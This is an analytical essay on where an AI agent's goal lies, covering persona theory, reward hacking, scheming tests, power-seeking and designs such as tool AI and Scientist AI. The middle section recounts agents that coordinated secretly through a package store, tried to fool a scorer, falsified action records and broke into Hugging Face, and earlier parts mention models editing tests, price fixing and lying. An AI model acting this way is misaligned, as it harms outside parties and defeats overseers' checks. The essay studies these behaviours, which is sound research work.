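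A new search can find moves that a network trained on earlier searches misses. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines 8,648 puzzles that one of Leela's networks gets wrong in its final layer and finds that adding a search of 2,048 positions solves about 99 percent of them.

### Paying for search now or later

Developers can use computing power to train a better network or to let the finished system search longer. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) measures the effect of longer search with the network and the opponent held fixed. Raising the search from 200 to 1,600 visits per move increased the match score from 0.318 to 0.748, a gain of about 320 Elo points by the standard formula. According to the paper, a search that improves the current move isn't necessarily best for producing training data, since searches that use less compute allow more games.

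For language models, extra search often means drawing several answers to the same question. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) look for the best combination of model size, training data and number of answers. In their formulas, a model with N parameters needs about 6ND operations to train on D tokens (pieces of text), and about 2Nk operations per token to produce k answers. The computation needed for one answer from a model with 70 billion parameters can therefore produce 140 answers from a model with 500 million.

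They fitted their formulas to 106 models, all with fewer than a billion parameters. When the budget includes repeated answers, the best choice is a much smaller model, trained on far more text than the usual 20 tokens per parameter and sampled many times. They then trained models of this kind, which did better than models trained by the usual rule. Their recommendations for much larger models are extrapolations.

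The benefit of repeated attempts depends heavily on how the small model's chance of success varies between questions. If it has a 3 percent chance of answering every question correctly, 140 independent attempts will include a correct answer about 99 percent of the time. If it has a 6 percent chance on half the questions and no chance on the rest, its average is still 3 percent, but 140 attempts will include a correct answer for only about half the questions. Roberts and colleagues allow for this by modelling how difficulty varies between questions.

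They also count a question as solved if any of the answers is right. This is reasonable when the answers are programs that can be tested automatically, but otherwise something has to recognise the right answer. A system that picks one of its 140 answers at random is still right only 3 percent of the time. The result therefore assumes a perfect judge that requires no computation, like the perfect predictor in the delivery example.

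In the simplified mathematical model in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which includes the judge, drawing more candidates is a better use of computing power than more training if the judge is good and the task is easy enough. The advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) analyses another simplified model, in which training also changes how quickly extra attempts reduce the error. While training is still making attempts more effective, the best policy puts more of the budget into training than it would if their effectiveness were fixed.

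## Where is the goal of an agent built from a language model?

A language model starts as a predictor. In *pretraining*, a network receives the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Researchers call the result a *base model*. After further training, the same network can spend days writing software or, as happened in July 2026, breaking into another company's computers. A system that does this is pursuing a goal, which could come from several places.

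### From next token to next action

A base model can already serve as a rough assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that an engineer can write a transcript of a conversation between a person and a helpful assistant, stop where the assistant is about to reply, and let the model continue. In 2021, one team put fourteen sample conversations before the user's question. The model still only predicts text, but the engineer has chosen a beginning that a helpful reply is likely to follow.

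In *post-training*, developers adjust the model's parameters to make the replies they prefer more probable. They may also use reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming problems, where an automatic scorer rewards success. A program then passes the model's outputs to tools and adds the results to the model's next input. Upreti and colleagues describe the usual arrangement as a language model in a loop with planning, memory, tools and *control flow*, which determines what model or tool to call next, how to handle errors and when to stop.

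| Stage | Prediction | Selection | Standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | The next token of an existing document | The training algorithm selects parameters | Probability given to the actual next token |
| Prompting a base model | The assistant's reply in a transcript | An engineer selects the transcript | Usefulness of the likely reply |
| Training as an assistant | The assistant's reply | The training algorithm selects parameters | Developers' preferences |
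| Reinforcement learning on tasks | The next step of an attempt | The training algorithm selects parameters | The scorer's verdict |
| Use with tools | The next message or command | The system selects actions | Disputed |

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to say what the network predicts. Suppose a model has to make a program pass its tests. It can repair the program, which works 60 percent of the time, or edit the tests, which always works. Programmers in the training data edit the tests 1 percent of the time, so the base model does too. Among its successful attempts, the share with edited tests is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.6), or about 1.7 percent, so if developers train the model to imitate those attempts, it will edit the tests that often. Each further round multiplies the odds of editing the tests by 1/0.6, and after ten rounds in total the model edits them 63 percent of the time.

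This looks like a network that has acquired a new disposition to do whatever passes the tests, but it could still be predicting a character about whom it now has more evidence. If 1 percent of programmers always edit the tests and the rest never do, 63 percent is also the correct forecast for a programmer who has passed ten such tests in a row. Marks and colleagues describe a view on which all fine-tuning works as an update about who is writing, though they think this is somewhat too strong.

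### The instruction

The written instruction is the simplest candidate for the goal. An operator can change it without changing the network, and the agent then does something else, so the instruction comes close to passing the replacement test. It can also lead the agent to use means that nobody wrote down. According to Marks and colleagues, when researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to run a simulated business and maximise its profits, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations.

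But the same words don't always work as an instruction. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation formatting, it treated the request as a line in a computer file and wrote the rest of the file instead of a poem. The instruction sets a goal only because training has disposed the network to treat text in a certain position as a request and to portray someone who carries it out.

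### The character

Marks and colleagues argue that the goals belong mainly to the Assistant, the character the model portrays. They describe a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A base model continued the story by having David write a lukewarm reference. To do this, the model had to represent what David wanted and how a poor reference would help him get it, but it didn't need any interest in the job itself. On their account, pretraining teaches a network to portray many such characters, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant.

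Marks and colleagues credit the idea to earlier writers, including the pseudonymous author janus in 2022 and Hubinger and colleagues in 2023. In its purest form, which they call the *operating system* view, the network is like a law of physics. The same law governs falling rocks and people with opposing aims, and has no aims itself.

The best evidence that the goal belongs to the character is how training generalises. Training a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests can lead it to express a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. This doesn't happen if the requests explicitly ask for insecure code, even though the model learns to write the same code. A habit of writing insecure code would explain neither result. Both make sense if training provides evidence about what the Assistant is like, since someone who plants security flaws unasked is probably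 malicious, while someone who does so on request is just following instructions.

A character can also acquire a goal that no training rewarded. Researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a sentence about being careful not to reveal a secret goal, and left the goal blank. The model filled in the blank with making paperclips, a stock example from stories about dangerous AI. This shows that the network can supply a goal from its knowledge of fictional AIs. It is much weaker evidence that anything in the system would pursue that goal, because the model only had to finish a sentence.

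### Dispositions in the network

Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour in a network that has no character to portray. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go from random parameters without using any human games. Marks and colleagues accept that something similar could happen in a language model, but they expect training to reuse the characters already there, because that is an easy way to meet the developers' standard. They also expect that much more post-training will give other kinds of goal-directedness more opportunity to develop. Their impression, based on intuition rather than measurement, is that the character remained as good a guide to behaviour in 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

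One possible case falls between a character's goal and a goal of the network's own. Suppose a model can portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to portray an Alice who lies, or it could portray Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up. In the second case neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know what happened, but the user still gets a false impression of what the system knows. Developers would have to change how the network switches between characters, because neither character has a dishonest goal.

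Marks and colleagues call such a mechanism a *router*. A router trained to keep users talking could try one character after another until one worked, even if none of the characters cared how long the conversation lasted. They expect a router to be much simpler than the characters it selects and to have a goal that follows predictably from its training. On a more extreme view, the network has elaborate goals of its own, and the Assistant is a mask it wears to achieve them. People who hold this view often draw the network as a *shoggoth*, a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories. The cat poem counts against strong versions of this view, because outside a conversation the network usually continues the text, much as a base model would.

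### The surrounding program

There is a strong case that the goal is in the program when the program compares the options, as in a loop that picks the delivery schedule with the lowest forecast cost. A line of code sets the standard for choosing. If a programmer changes that line to compare delivery times, the system has a new goal, and the model can keep forecasting as before.

Many agent programs run the model's next command, return the result and repeat until the model signals that the task is finished or the budget runs out. Such a program supplies a stopping rule but compares nothing, and the network selects the actions. The program can still affect the goal through memory. If it shortens the record of a long task and drops a limit that the user set at the start, the agent may continue without following that limit, even though neither the user nor the network has changed.

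The location of the goal differs between systems that use the same model, and one system may have goals in several places. When those goals agree, behaviour doesn't show which one is responsible. An agent that writes secure code may be following an instruction, portraying a careful programmer or repeating what scorers rewarded.

### The schemer in the text and the schemer in the network

David's lukewarm reference is *instrumental*, meaning he writes it because it helps him get something else. *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, a proposal for building controllable AI on top of predictors, distinguishes instrumental behaviour in a predicted text from instrumental behaviour by the model that predicts it. It argues that the second kind must show up as a bias somewhere in the model's predictions. If the model shifts a probability to bring about some later result, that probability is no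 longer its best estimate.

One proposed test is to cut existing texts in half and have the model write new second halves. Suppose that in 1,000 stories about ambitious employees, the employee wins the desired promotion in 300. In a good predictor's versions, the employees will scheme as much as in the originals, and about 300 will succeed. Chance alone would rarely move the count by more than about 30. If 450 succeed, the model is biased towards endings in which the schemers succeed.

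That still might not be a goal. The model could have learned a bias towards happy endings, or it could predict office politics badly. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* notes that fine-tuning made GPT-4's probabilities less accurate on a test of general knowledge, but doesn't treat this as proof that the model was seeking anything. A goal becomes more likely if the errors favour the same result in many different settings, and if the model reaches that result by different routes as circumstances require. Nobody can check every possible goal this way, and a model that detected the test could behave differently during it.

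Looking ahead isn't proof either. In the usual architecture for language models, the calculation for one token can store information that helps predict a later one. Training can encourage this simply because it makes later predictions more accurate.

Comparing a tuned model with its own base model avoids some of these problems, because the base model shows what the prediction would have been. In one such experiment, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user offers it one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads means calculating the chance of rolling a total of seven with two dice, and tails means writing a program to work out how to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. The message breaks off just before the user reports the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time.

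The researchers repeated this with five tasks that the model tends to prefer and five that it tends to avoid. They tested each of the 25 pairings twice, swapping which task was assigned to heads, for a total of 50 versions. The tuned model gave substantially higher probabilities to whichever result led to the preferred task, while the base model typically gave each result about 50 percent. Because of the swap, a bias toward the word "heads" can't explain the difference.

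This preference makes the tuned model a worse forecaster of fair coins. If we count only heads and tails, its probabilities in the dice example are about 0.99 and 0.01. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, these would average about −2.25 on a fair coin, while an even forecast would score −0.69. The bias also appears in words that belong to the user, where the Assistant isn't supposed to be speaking.

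When a learned preference conflicted with an accurate forecast in the experiment, the output followed the preference, but this doesn't show where the preference is located. Marks and colleagues point out that the network might have adopted the Assistant's preferences as its own, or might have learned to predict stories that go the way the Assistant would like. The Assistant's traits might also have spread to every character the network portrays, including the user.

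When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given a document that begins as a numbered list of instructions for producing anthrax, with no conversation around it, it always changes the subject. The obvious continuation is the next step in the list, but post-training has disposed the model to avoid it even when nobody has addressed the Assistant.

Researchers could extend the coin experiment by telling the model that the coin is fair, that its only job is to forecast the result, and that nobody will carry out either task. The instruction would have overridden the preference if the model's probabilities returned to 50 percent, but not if they stayed near 99 percent. Removing one part of the instruction at a time would make the test more informative, because a bias that disappears only when the tasks have no consequences looks more like planning than one that disappears whenever the word "forecast" appears.

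Tests of this kind need an independent event that can prove a forecast wrong. When an agent writes a command and a program runs it, the command doesn't predict such an event. The forecast and the choice are the same output, as they are when a model prepares the end of a rhyme. Asking whether the Assistant would have written the command doesn't provide an independent check, because the Assistant exists only in the network's portrayal of it. Calibration on other people's texts is therefore only indirect evidence about the agent's own actions.

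### Agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reconstructs what happened from about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

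The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each received a program and had to exploit a particular flaw in it to retrieve a secret piece of data, the *flag*. They were told that any other approach would count as a failure. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way, which they hadn't planned. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

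Within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without using the flaw. They mostly avoided relying on this method because they had read the paper about the test and concluded that a scorer would examine how they got the flag. They then put enormous effort into finding a way to deceive this scorer. But OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, and the calculated flags would have passed.

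According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. It had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these agents, 97 were classified as interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was classified as the main motive for around 60 percent, and solutions or records for roughly 30 percent. METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail, and it considers the two motives hard to separate, since a record of another agent's attempt could also contain clues about the scorer.

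The agents' assigned task was not to learn about the scorer, and many recognised that the attack was outside the task's limits. One noted this and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The instruction could explain this behaviour if the agents kept its goal, to get a pass, and dropped its restriction on how. But the agents also instructed each other, and the classifiers found that 25 of the 100 had joined at least partly because another agent had assigned them work or because they were dividing up the work.

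The goal could also plausibly be a disposition from reinforcement learning, since rewarding a network for a scorer's approval could make it attentive to scorers in general. Agents tried to falsify the record of their actions but showed no interest in falsifying their written reasoning, although a scorer with the full record could have read both. This difference seems to support the reinforcement learning explanation. METR isn't sure what caused it, but suggests that training may have taught the agents not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning. It says they could also have got this idea from the paper about the test.

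Other behaviour fits less well with a simple drive to pass. Some agents ran experiments that risked or ruined their own chances of passing to gather information for the others, though several thought they already had no chance. A researcher told METR that training had included collaboration with other agents in some cases. One agent vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, saying it would be social engineering, while the wider attack continued. This behaviour could come from a character who is loyal to teammates and has a few firm scruples, or from a collection of separate habits learned in training.

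The surrounding program gave the agents a shared package store, impossible tasks, and budgets that let some of them run for days. This didn't necessarily give the agents a new goal, but it made some ways of trying to get a pass much more available than others.

We can't tell from one incident which of these explanations is right. Around 95 percent of the agents ran on a single research model, which METR couldn't query, and its investigation didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour. The agents also read each other's messages, so 97 similar answers out of 100 are much weaker evidence than 97 independent ones. Their written reasoning is useful evidence of the plans they followed, but a network portraying a determined hacker would write the same kind of reasoning as one that had acquired a drive to pass tests.

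Researchers could learn more by rerunning the test with one change at a time. They could tell some agents that the scorer checks only the flag. Agents whose goal is to pass should then submit the calculated flag and stop. They could tell other agents that nobody will score the task. If those agents still investigated scorers, the behavior would probably come from training rather than from anything they expected to gain in that run.

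### When the predictor has no goal

A base model that continues other people's documents has no goal in the relevant sense if its errors don't favour any particular outcome. It can portray David scheming for a promotion, but the promotion is still David's goal. The same can be true of a model inside an agent if it only forecasts the cost of each delivery schedule and a line of code selects one.

This needs testing for a tuned model, and the coin experiment gives a reason to doubt it for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The bias is far from a hidden plan, but a pure predictor wouldn't have it.

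When the network chooses the commands itself after extensive reinforcement learning, the claim that it has no goal is defensible only in a narrower sense. The claim is then that the network portrays a character and the goal belongs to that character. If this is right, developers can change the agent's goal by changing what training implies about the character, as they did when they openly asked for insecure code. If it is wrong, the character may improve while a router or some other learned disposition keeps selecting the same actions.

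## Which arguments about AI risk need separate parts, and which need only the roles?

Some arguments about AI risk predict what capable agents will do. Others recommend leaving out the planner, inspecting the predictor or replacing the goal. An argument needs only the two roles if it would still apply to a very capable agent built like the commuter's note, which has no separate places for beliefs and wants. It needs separate parts if it requires someone to change or remove one thing while the rest keeps working.

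### Joining a predictor to any goal

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name *orthogonality thesis* to the claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. One argument for it starts with an excellent predictor. Someone could write a program that uses the predictor to forecast the outcomes of many possible actions, scores those outcomes with a utility function U, and carries out the action with the highest score. The program works the same way for any U that a computer can calculate, so a capable agent could exist with almost any goal.

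The premise about predictor and planner is that at least one design combines them with an arbitrary goal. That design has separate parts, but one example is enough to show that such an agent is possible. The conclusion would hold even if every agent anyone ever trained mixed the two roles completely. Someone who thinks great intelligence brings good goals would have to explain why giving the program a bad goal should stop the forecasts or the comparison from working. Even if the predictor needs its own planner to direct its attention, that planner's goal is accuracy, and accurate forecasts are as useful for pursuing a bad goal as a good one.

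The argument doesn't show which agents training is likely to produce. We can write the commuter's spreadsheet for someone who likes getting wet, but that doesn't show how many commuters like it. So a claim that advanced AI will probably have bad goals needs a further premise about training.

### Why many goals favour gaining power

Money, computing power and continued operation help with many goals. An agent that is good at choosing actions by their consequences will therefore often try to secure them, whatever its final goal. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved versions of this claim for optimal policies in certain environments.

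Suppose a robot must end its day in one of ten rooms. The left-hand door leads to one room and locks behind the robot, while the right-hand door leads to a corridor with the other nine. The robot's goal gives each room a random value between 0 and 1. The best room is equally likely to be any of the ten, so an optimal robot goes right for 90 percent of goals. This holds whether the robot chooses a door by searching with a world model or by reading it off a card that somebody prepared for its goal. The argument needs only competent selection, which may have happened during training.

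The 90 percent figure depends on how we draw the goals and on gaining power having no downside for the robot. Suppose going right carries a penalty of 0.5, perhaps because somebody has asked the robot not to and it gives that request some weight. It then goes right for only 40 percent of the goals. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* makes a similar point about people. Someone who likes money has some incentive to rob a badly guarded bank, but usually has stronger reasons not to.

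That essay also examines two more detailed stories of how AI could take over. In one, which Hubinger has defended, a model behaves well in training only because this helps it reach some other goal later. In the other, from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, a model learns to value reward and seizes control of its reward after deployment. Both stories require a goal that stays the same from one task to the next and extends beyond the current round of training. Flexible planning alone isn't enough, because an assistant can plan without such a goal. It might set reminders today so that a user gets to a meeting next Thursday, then investigate a scientific question tomorrow, taking its goals from its instructions each time.

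A model whose only goal is the reward for its current task has little reason to take over the world after training. The behavior of the agents that broke into Hugging Face partly supports this. They went far outside their instructions, apparently to pass a test, but the incident doesn't show that they had any goal that would have outlasted the test.

None of this requires a separable planner, since a lasting goal could be spread throughout a network. The argument is weakest on whether training produces such a goal. People often argue that it does, on the grounds that countless harmful long-term goals would lead a model to behave well in training, while very few goals match what people want. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* answers with a parody by the AI researcher Quintin Pope. An image generator could secretly draw a llama in its early layers and erase it before drawing what the user asked for.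 It could draw countless different llamas, but that is no reason to think it draws any.

### Showing a plan instead of carrying it out

In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) complained that the Singularity Institute, which hoped to build safe AI agents, had neglected a safer option he called *tool AI*. Holden Karnofsky was then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. A forum user reposted this part of his critique as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

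Karnofsky's tool and his agent both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool displays it along with its likely results and the best alternatives. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and shows the best one, which the driver can ignore. Karnofsky argued that whenever programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, they can choose to display the answer. Such a program would have no reason to trick anyone, because nothing in it tries to bring about a result.

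Karnofsky's proposal requires separating execution from the rest of the system, but not the predictor from the planner. A program that calculates the best action contains both. Even if they are tangled together in a neural network, it is easy to leave out execution by sending the network's output to a screen. It is harder to meet his other premise, that nothing selects what the screen shows by its effect on the person who reads it.

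In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky disputes this premise. Karnofsky had sketched his tool as a short program that tries every possible action and reports the best. According to Yudkowsky, the sketch leaves out how the program would understand what the user wants, predict consequences, find a good plan without trying them all, and explain that plan. If someone asks a chess computer why a move is best, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions, so something has to choose a summary.

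Suppose a medical tool finds that a treatment would give a patient who accepts it 10 units of health. After a full report, 60 percent of patients accept, and after a report that omits a side effect, 90 percent do. If the tool ranks reports by the patient's expected health, the full report scores 6 and the misleading one scores 9. Ranking reports by accuracy can also be dangerous. In an example that Yudkowsky adapts from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool replies that death is certain and close. The patient then commits suicide, which makes the forecast correct and the cost of a cure zero.

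A fixed format, such as always listing the ten most likely results, would avoid selecting reports by their effects, but it would make many plans harder to understand. *Tools versus agents* imagines a tool that is asked to prevent human suffering and offers two plans, one of which is to kill everyone. The user could reject a plan that is so obviously terrible. A long technical plan whose harm no reader would notice is a harder case.

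The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would lose to agents, partly because waiting for a person slows tools down. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to make a decision, making the rest of the system infinitely fast can only double its speed. Gwern also argues that acting improves thinking, because a system that can choose its data, its experiments and how long to compute will learn more than one that can't. An agent could also choose not to act, so with enough data to learn when acting helps, it should do at least as well as a tool.

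The point about speed is a strong reason to expect people to build agents. The point about thinking supports less than Gwern claims. Many of the choices on the list, such as which part of an image to process or how quickly to adjust a network's parameters, are choices among computations. A tool could make all of them and still only display its answers. Choosing experiments is different. Karnofsky's answer was that the tool can recommend collecting more data, and people can gradually let it collect some kinds by itself. That would keep people in control at first, but it is also a way for a tool to become an agent.

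A systems administrator who commented under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* said he routinely writes a program that answers a question and, once it is reliable, lets it act with as little human input as possible. Language models have followed a similar course. In an undated answer to *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, one respondent called both camps "fairly wrong" because general AI systems had arrived and were "extremely non-agentic". Since then, developers have put the same kind of system in loops that run for days. Karnofsky was right that execution is a separate step, which is also why adding it took so little work.

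### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more thorough separation called *Scientist AI*. The system has two learned components. A world model generates theories that explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to give the probability of an answer to any question. Both components fill the predictor role. The system has no goals and can only return probabilities.

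The system is supposed to average over every plausible theory instead of picking one. If two theories explain the data equally well, and one implies a 90 percent chance that an action does serious harm while the other implies 1 percent, the system should estimate 45.5 percent. A system that had picked the second theory would estimate 1 percent and let the action go ahead.

A system built without a planner can still plan. Bengio and colleagues use Go to show that simple rules can have consequences that are hard to calculate, and they describe optimal play as exact inference from those rules. But working out the best move means comparing moves by their consequences. An inference machine that can answer "Which move gives Black the best chance?" can presumably also answer "Which email would persuade this person to resign?" The safety claim is therefore that the system has no goal of its own that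 biases its answers, though someone else could still use it to plan.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the argument for that claim more formally. Its premises are roughly these:

- Text reaches the predictor as evidence about who said what, so that "Anna wrote that the bridge is safe" is a fact to explain and not a style to imitate.
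- Training rewards a good fit to a fixed set of data. It never rewards a prediction for what happened after somebody used it.
- Any selection of actions takes place in ordinary program code, which people can read.
- The same predictor estimates whether releasing an answer would cause harm, and the code withholds answers that look too dangerous.

The training rule is the premise about predictor and planner. It is meant to prevent a planner with its own goal from forming inside the predictor, and everything else relies on this. The last premise involves comparing the odds of a disaster if the system answers with the odds if it stays silent. If the chance of disaster is 0.1 percent when the system stays silent and 1 percent when it answers, answering raises the natural logarithm of the odds by about 2.3, so a system with its threshold set at 1 would withhold the answer.

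A predictor could still turn out dangerous by accident. Bengio and colleagues consider harms that would require it to underestimate danger consistently across many questions, and prove that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Bengio and colleagues define R by sorting all the predictors that training could start from into bands with roughly equal training error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. For illustration, if R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because coordinated errors are rare, and that C is small because training doesn't select for such errors.

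The value of C is critical to this argument. If a disaster required 100 wrong answers, and each were wrong independently half the time, the chance of getting all 100 wrong would be about 10^−30. But in a trained network, a single feature can affect many answers. A predictor that had learned to underrate harm from computer systems might get all 100 wrong for that one reason. The bound allows for this through C, but C could then be enormous. This resembles the argument about counting harmful goals, except that here the counting supports safety. Both arguments depend on how training selects among the possibilities.

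The coin experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives evidence for both sides. One learned preference biased many forecasts, so a single trait can produce many coordinated errors. But the bias came mainly from the kind of training that Bengio and colleagues forbid, which supports their view that such training is the source of the danger.

The separation is built in, but developers could undo it by accident. Bengio and colleagues rule out choosing between versions of the predictor based on the results of using them. A company might follow this rule in training but still keep whichever version the most customers renewed, and so select predictors by their consequences.

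The 2026 argument also leaves out misuse, honest mistakes and the safety of agents built around the predictor. Those agents matter a great deal, since a harmless predictor inside a loop that selects actions can be part of a powerful optimiser. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent program that proposes to install a software patch, and treats Scientist AI as a source of forecasts that still needs independent verification and operational controls. The Scientist AI proposal has little experimental support so far. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers had tried the inference methods only on small, specialised theories. The 2026 paper lists requirements for converting text into evidence about who said what, but gives no finished method.

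### Checking a plan before anyone carries it out

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024 that an AI's outputs should come with a proof of safety. Their framework combines an explicit world model, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the output against both. They argue that a plan is safe to carry out if the world model is accurate enough, the specification covers the harms people care about, and the proof is valid.

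Plan checking needs a separate predictor only in the checker. The system that proposes the plans can be a single network that nobody understands. Engineers build the checker's model themselves, so they don't have to find it inside a trained network. This makes plan checking less demanding than proposals that depend on a trained agent's internal structure.

The checker can't save effort by using the agent's own model, because that model may have dropped details that safety depends on. For example, the delivery robot's simpler model merged the red and blue desks, so a checker using it can't determine whether a plan breaks the rule "never leave a parcel at the red desk".

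A planner that searches hard will tend to find the checker's mistakes. Suppose the checker wrongly approves one dangerous plan in a thousand. The risk from a single dangerous plan is small, but if the system revises and resubmits until something passes, a thousand independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of getting a dangerous plan through. This can happen even if the planner has no goal of getting dangerous plans approved, as long as such plans score well on the goal it does have and nobody limits the number of attempts.

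Plan checking is therefore most promising where people already have reliable models and can state clearly what must not happen, as with a robot arm in a fenced cell. Checking a plan to reorganise a company is much harder, because no one has an accurate model of how the employees would react.

### Replacing the goal inside a finished network

In 2022 Wentworth suggested aligning an AI by "retargeting the search". He supposed that training might produce a network with a general search process, which takes a target as input and looks for ways to reach it. He also supposed that the network would have an internal concept of something people want it to aim at, such as what its users intend. Researchers could then find where the network stores its target and put that concept there.

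This proposal depends more on a network's internal structure than any of the others. The search, the target and the new concept must all be separable, and researchers have to find them because nobody built them in. If these parts exist, the method would be very powerful, because nobody would have to write human values down as a formula and the network would keep everything it had learned about the world.

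In Sokoban, for example, a good player learns never to push a box into a corner unless the corner is a target. Suppose researchers changed the network's representation of the targets so that the agent aimed to put boxes in corners. If the network uses its current goal to work out which pushes are bad, it should adapt. But training might have built in a habit of ignoring all pushes into corners without targets, because considering them never helped. This habit would look like part of the planner but contain information about the old goal, so the network would search for a way to reach the new goal only among moves that suited the old one.

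Bush and colleagues changed the Sokoban network's plans, which is encouraging, but it isn't clear that they changed its goal. Language models raise a further problem, because an agent's goal may have several sources, and replacing one might leave the others to determine the agent's behavior.

### Services and assembled agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objects that studies of superintelligence have usually treated it as the mind of a rational agent guided by a utility function, an idealised model of a human decision-maker. His alternative is a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded job. One service might design circuits, another test them, and a third translate the manual. Together they could do everything a superintelligent agent could do, though no single service's task would span the whole world.

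People already assemble agents from components that come from separate sources. In medical care, a patient supplies the goal, a laboratory supplies information about the patient's condition, a doctor plans the treatment, and a nurse carries it out. A company has legal goals but can't think, so its directors do the planning. AI could supply any of these components. A planning service could take a goal and a description of the situation, return a plan, and then start over with the next client.

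Dividing AI into services makes it safer only if the boundaries between services hold, but the parts inside each service can be completely entangled. Engineers build the boundaries and can see what passes across them. If a planning service has a goal of its own, though, its plans may serve both that goal and the client's, just as a consultant may recommend work that only their own firm can do. Asking several independently built services for plans would help expose this bias. Copies of one model would be much less useful, because they would probably share it.

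The components can also combine in ways nobody planned, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Even a collection of services that stays within its boundaries makes it easier to build something more dangerous. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* argues that anyone who can build an aligned agent, whether from tools or some other way, can probably use the same methods to build a misaligned one. It also quotes Drexler's statement that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

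### What it costs to keep the roles apart

The main disadvantage of requiring separate parts is that mixing the roles often saves resources. For example, a world model that serves a single goal can combine prediction and planning in one part. *End-to-end* training, which adjusts the whole system at once to improve its final results, encourages such savings because it changes whatever improves those results, regardless of which component an engineer meant to do the work.

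Separation can also save resources. Bengio and colleagues argue that learning how the world works takes far less data than learning the answer to every question about it. A system with a good world model can generate its own practice examples, including rare and dangerous situations. AlphaGo Zero used the rules of Go to generate its own practice games.

Which effect is larger probably depends on how many goals the system has to serve. Suppose training a tangled system costs 1 unit per goal, while a general world model costs 5 units once, plus 0.2 for each goal that uses it. For three goals, the tangled systems cost 3 units and the separate design costs 5.6. For ten goals, the tangled systems cost 10 and the separate design costs 7. A company that sells one narrow product would therefore mix the roles, while a company that wants one system to handle everything has some reason to keep them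 apart. Even the second company might then blur the boundary by training the whole system end to end for a final improvement in performance.

Separating the roles takes more computing power or reduces performance from the start. The benefit comes later, when someone needs to inspect a forecast or replace a goal, and it may go mostly to people other than the developer. So a developer under competitive pressure may choose to mix the roles even when separating them would be better for society as a whole.

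### LeCun's modules

In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, published a design that is a good test of whether such boundaries last. *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* summarises its main components. A trained network, called the world model, predicts the results of actions at several levels of detail. A cost module, which its designers fix by hand, scores those results. An actor searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost. A configurator adjusts all the other modules for the task at hand, though LeCun leaves open how it does so.

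In theory, the predictor, the goal and the planner are separate modules. The summary argues that this separation would make the agent much easier to interpret. If engineers could decode the states that the world model predicts, they could read each plan and stop any that would lead to a catastrophe. They could also improve the world model without rewriting the goal.

But a module's label doesn't determine what it learns. Suppose a delivery van built on this design can take a bridge in 20 minutes or a tunnel in 25. Its cost module counts only minutes, so the van takes the bridge. The noise wakes people who live beside the bridge, and they complain. The developers then keep the cost module fixed and train the rest of the system to reduce complaints. Training can't make the cost module penalize noise, but it can adjust the world model until it predicts that the bridge takes 30 minutes. The van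 then switches to the tunnel, and the complaints stop.

The world model's false forecast now encodes a preference about noise. An engineer who read the van's plans would conclude that it was choosing the faster route. If the van later had to carry urgent medicine, and someone set the cost module to consider only speed, it would still take the tunnel. Because it never uses the bridge, it would never collect the data needed to correct the mistake.

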